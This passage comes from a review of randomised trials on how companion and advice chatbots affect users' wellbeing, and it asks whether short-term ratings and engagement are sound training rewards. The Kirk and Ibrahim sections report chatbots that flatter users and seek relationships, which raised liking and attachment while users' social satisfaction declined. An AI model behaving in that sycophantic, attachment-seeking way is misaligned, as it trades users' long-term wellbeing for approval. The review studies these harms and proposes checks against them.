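Mood after a chat fell by 0.12 points per session with the relationship-seeking versions and by 0.04 with the others, which implies that the relationship-seeking versions' advantage shrank from about 3.3 points at the start to about 1.8 by the end. The 0.04-point decline was not statistically significant, but that alone does not establish that the two slopes differ, so it is less certain that the mood advantage shrank than that engagement fell.

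A reward based on mood or engagement would have pushed the model towards seeking relationships without improving users' wellbeing. The estimate for emotional health is precise enough that a benefit above 0.05 standard deviations is unlikely. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training systematically overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long run. The questionnaires also could not detect bad advice, and the same vector made the model more sycophantic.

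Participants became more attached to the chatbot even as it appealed to them less. Their sadness at parting rose whichever version they used, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person develops this pattern.

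The behavioural evidence is weaker. At the end of the trial, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, but the rate did not differ clearly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Attachment is not necessarily harmful, since people also grow attached to friends, but in this trial it came without the usual benefits of friendship.

### Three weeks of agreement

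Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They divided 1,364 participants from across the United States into four groups. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to affirm people's views in one group, stay neutral in another and challenge them in the third. The fourth group had no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about things they had done or were considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

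People consistently felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one. They found it more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more willing to act on its advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

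All those immediate signals would therefore have rewarded sycophancy, even helpfulness, which might have seemed a safer choice because it did not favour the friendlier model in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The later harm was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. People spent as much time with others as before, and their general mood did not worsen. But none of the later results favoured the higher-rated version.

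Letting users choose would not help. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

OpenAI announced a trial it had run with the MIT Media Lab in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) that 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

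People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for each person's starting levels. This is a reason not to reward time spent, but participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly might well have talked more.

In a trial that randomly assigned people to versions of a chatbot, those given the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day and those given text for 4.4. With usage held constant, the voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent. But the voice increased usage, so holding usage constant removes part of its effect. The trial therefore does not show whether the version people use more makes them lonelier. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in loneliness across all participants could have been seasonal.

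In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined whom participants in the same trial wanted to talk to about personal matters. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 points among those with personal topics but barely changed among those with non-personal topics, so the personal conversations probably caused the change.

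Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other. Participants rated the AI above the human only if they had said they preferred the AI. An automated grader found the AI's messages equally empathetic whether or not people had preferred it, so the ratings partly reflected people's earlier preferences.

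Of the participants who talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person, regardless of what they had wanted at first. Using a chatbot can thus make people want to use it again, which is another reason to be careful about treating return visits as a reward.

### Advice that people followed

The UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

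Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on wellbeing than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Rewarding immediate wellbeing would therefore teach a chatbot to steer someone with a problem towards their hobbies, and the follow-up results do not support doing that.

The advice group followed suggestions more often but did not end up better off. This is evidence against rewarding advice that people act on, which a developer might prefer to do. Those who followed advice improved more than those who did not, but this was just as true of suggestions about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

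Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Wellbeing at follow-up was also slightly higher, though still no better than in the control group. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, however, memory of earlier chats had no effect on wellbeing.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that either had or lacked personal information about them. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. Ratings from a first conversation may therefore be a poor guide to what regular users think.

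### Trials in which people improved

A chatbot called overit has produced a clearer benefit. In one session of about 20 minutes, it talks with people about a painful breakup, looks for a belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helps them question it. Language models tend to validate users when told to both comfort and challenge them, so a separate call to the model checks whether the conversation has challenged the belief.

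In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults to overit or to a control group that only completed surveys. After seven days, distress scores on a 16-item questionnaire had fallen by 9.2 points in the overit group and 3.7 in the control group. After about five weeks, scores were down 9.8 and 7.3 points from the start. The overit group had kept its improvement, and the control group had partly caught up.

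The overit group also gave higher ratings right after the session: 6.3 for empathy and support compared with 4.8, and 7.9 out of 10 for willingness to recommend the app compared with 5.8. These ratings favored the same group as the later outcomes, but the control group was rating an app with no chatbot in it. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the better-liked of two chatbots also helps more, which we would need to know to choose between replies in training. Some participants found the challenges to their beliefs uncomfortable, so a chatbot that only comforted might have earned better ratings and helped less. Menzel and colleagues propose testing overit against a purely supportive chatbot.

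In the overit trial, users also reported straight after the session whether they had had a sudden insight. Those who had one improved more, and insight accounted for about a third of overit's benefit (1.8 of 5.4 points). Because it accounted for so little of the benefit, insight alone would make a poor surrogate. An index built on it would probably get the direction of the effect right but understate its size. However, flattery may raise reports of insight less easily than ratings of empathy, because the insight question is about a change in the user's thinking.

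Flourish is an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as journalling or paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave it to a random half of 486 American students and put the rest on a waiting list. Over six weeks, the app improved users' positive mood and sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness relative to the waiting list, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The gains were small, and three of the six authors have ties to the company. The trial did not test whether immediate ratings predicted these gains, but it suggests that a chatbot can help people by encouraging them to connect with others.

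The evidence for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, is weaker because the study had no control group. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. People often start using such an app when things are unusually bad, so some of them would have improved anyway.

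People in the study who used Ash on more days fared slightly better at week four. Ten extra days of use were associated with about 0.3 points more life satisfaction. The number of messages people sent did not predict how they fared, but it did predict stronger agreement that they and Ash were working towards shared goals. These links may not be causal, because people who are doing better may find it easier to keep up a routine. If they are causal, a reward for long exchanges would strengthen people's bond with the chatbot without improving their lives.

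### What a trial can add to training

None of these trials could replace the reward, because a trial gives only one average outcome for each version of the model. But a trial can still test whether a proxy favors the better version. Developers would randomly assign users to two versions, record the proxy after each conversation and the outcome some weeks later, and see whether the same version does better on both.

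Likeability was a poor guide to later emotional health in one comparison from Kirk and colleagues' trial. Emotional conversations scored 3.9 points higher for likeability than political ones at the first session, but after a month the people who had emotional conversations were in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. A trial can test a signal only over the range of behaviour it includes. In the same trial, appeal rose with relationship-seeking up to a moderate strength and then fell, and a comparison of two mild versions would have missed the fall.

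Trials can also supply data for fitting a surrogate, because they record early signals and later outcomes for the same people under randomly assigned versions. Kirk and colleagues tested 20 combinations of version, topic and memory, so a developer could look for early signals that predict which combinations lead to the best later outcomes. But only about 90 people finished the trial in each combination. A rough calculation from the trial's margins of error suggests that chance would typically shift a combination's average emotional health by about 0.05 standard deviations. Real differences of that size would be hard to detect, so a usable surrogate would have to pool data from many trials. Nobody has a collection of past experiments on wellbeing like the one Meta has for engagement.

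A release test is more practical. A company could randomly assign users to the current model or its planned replacement for three weeks, and hold back the new model if its users fared worse by more than a set margin. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the loss in social satisfaction with the sycophantic chatbot, would take roughly 400 people per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,300 per model, though measuring everyone beforehand would lower both numbers. OpenAI already had such groups in the A/B tests it ran before its April 2025 update. Asking them some weeks later how they were doing would have added little work but would have delayed the release.

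### What such trials can miss

People who drop out may differ from those who stay, and the studies vary widely in how many they kept.

| Study | People at the start | Share who finished or entered the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | About 95% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 91% |
| Menzel and colleagues, at seven days | 254 | 67% |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 39% |

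The last figure comes from Shi and colleagues' account. The exclusions included people who had used the chatbot too little. Longer studies have more trouble keeping participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and only 37.1% of them answered again about a year later.

In an invented example, half of an app's users improve by one point and half get worse by one point, so the average change is zero. If 60% of those who improved and 30% of those who got worse answer the final survey, the app will appear to have raised wellbeing by a third of a point. The Ash study counted only people who answered at week four, and these people used the app more than typical users did. A randomised control group helps only if people drop out in the same way in both groups.

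Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reports. Luettgau and colleagues could not check whether anyone followed the advice, and people who say they followed it may also say they feel better because they think the researchers expect them to. A chatbot can also change the standard people use when they answer. Users of the sycophantic chatbot may have been less satisfied with their friends because the chatbot made it so easy to feel understood, and not because their friends behaved differently.

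Serious harm to a few people, like the susceptible 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulations, may barely change an average. If a real model lowered the wellbeing of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for any of these trials to detect. Luettgau and colleagues looked at individuals and found that symptoms of depression or anxiety clearly worsened in about 6–8% of people, whatever they had discussed. But the participants came from the general population and had one conversation each, and a filter removed harmful replies before anyone saw them.

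Each trial also covers only a few model versions, which soon become outdated. Luettgau and colleagues published results in November 2025 for a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues began in January 2026 with a version more than a year old. A finding about a signal may still hold for later models. If people rate flattery as helpful in one chatbot, they will probably do so in the next. But a developer would still have to repeat the check after training a new model on that signal, since the model may learn ways to score well on it that no earlier trial included.
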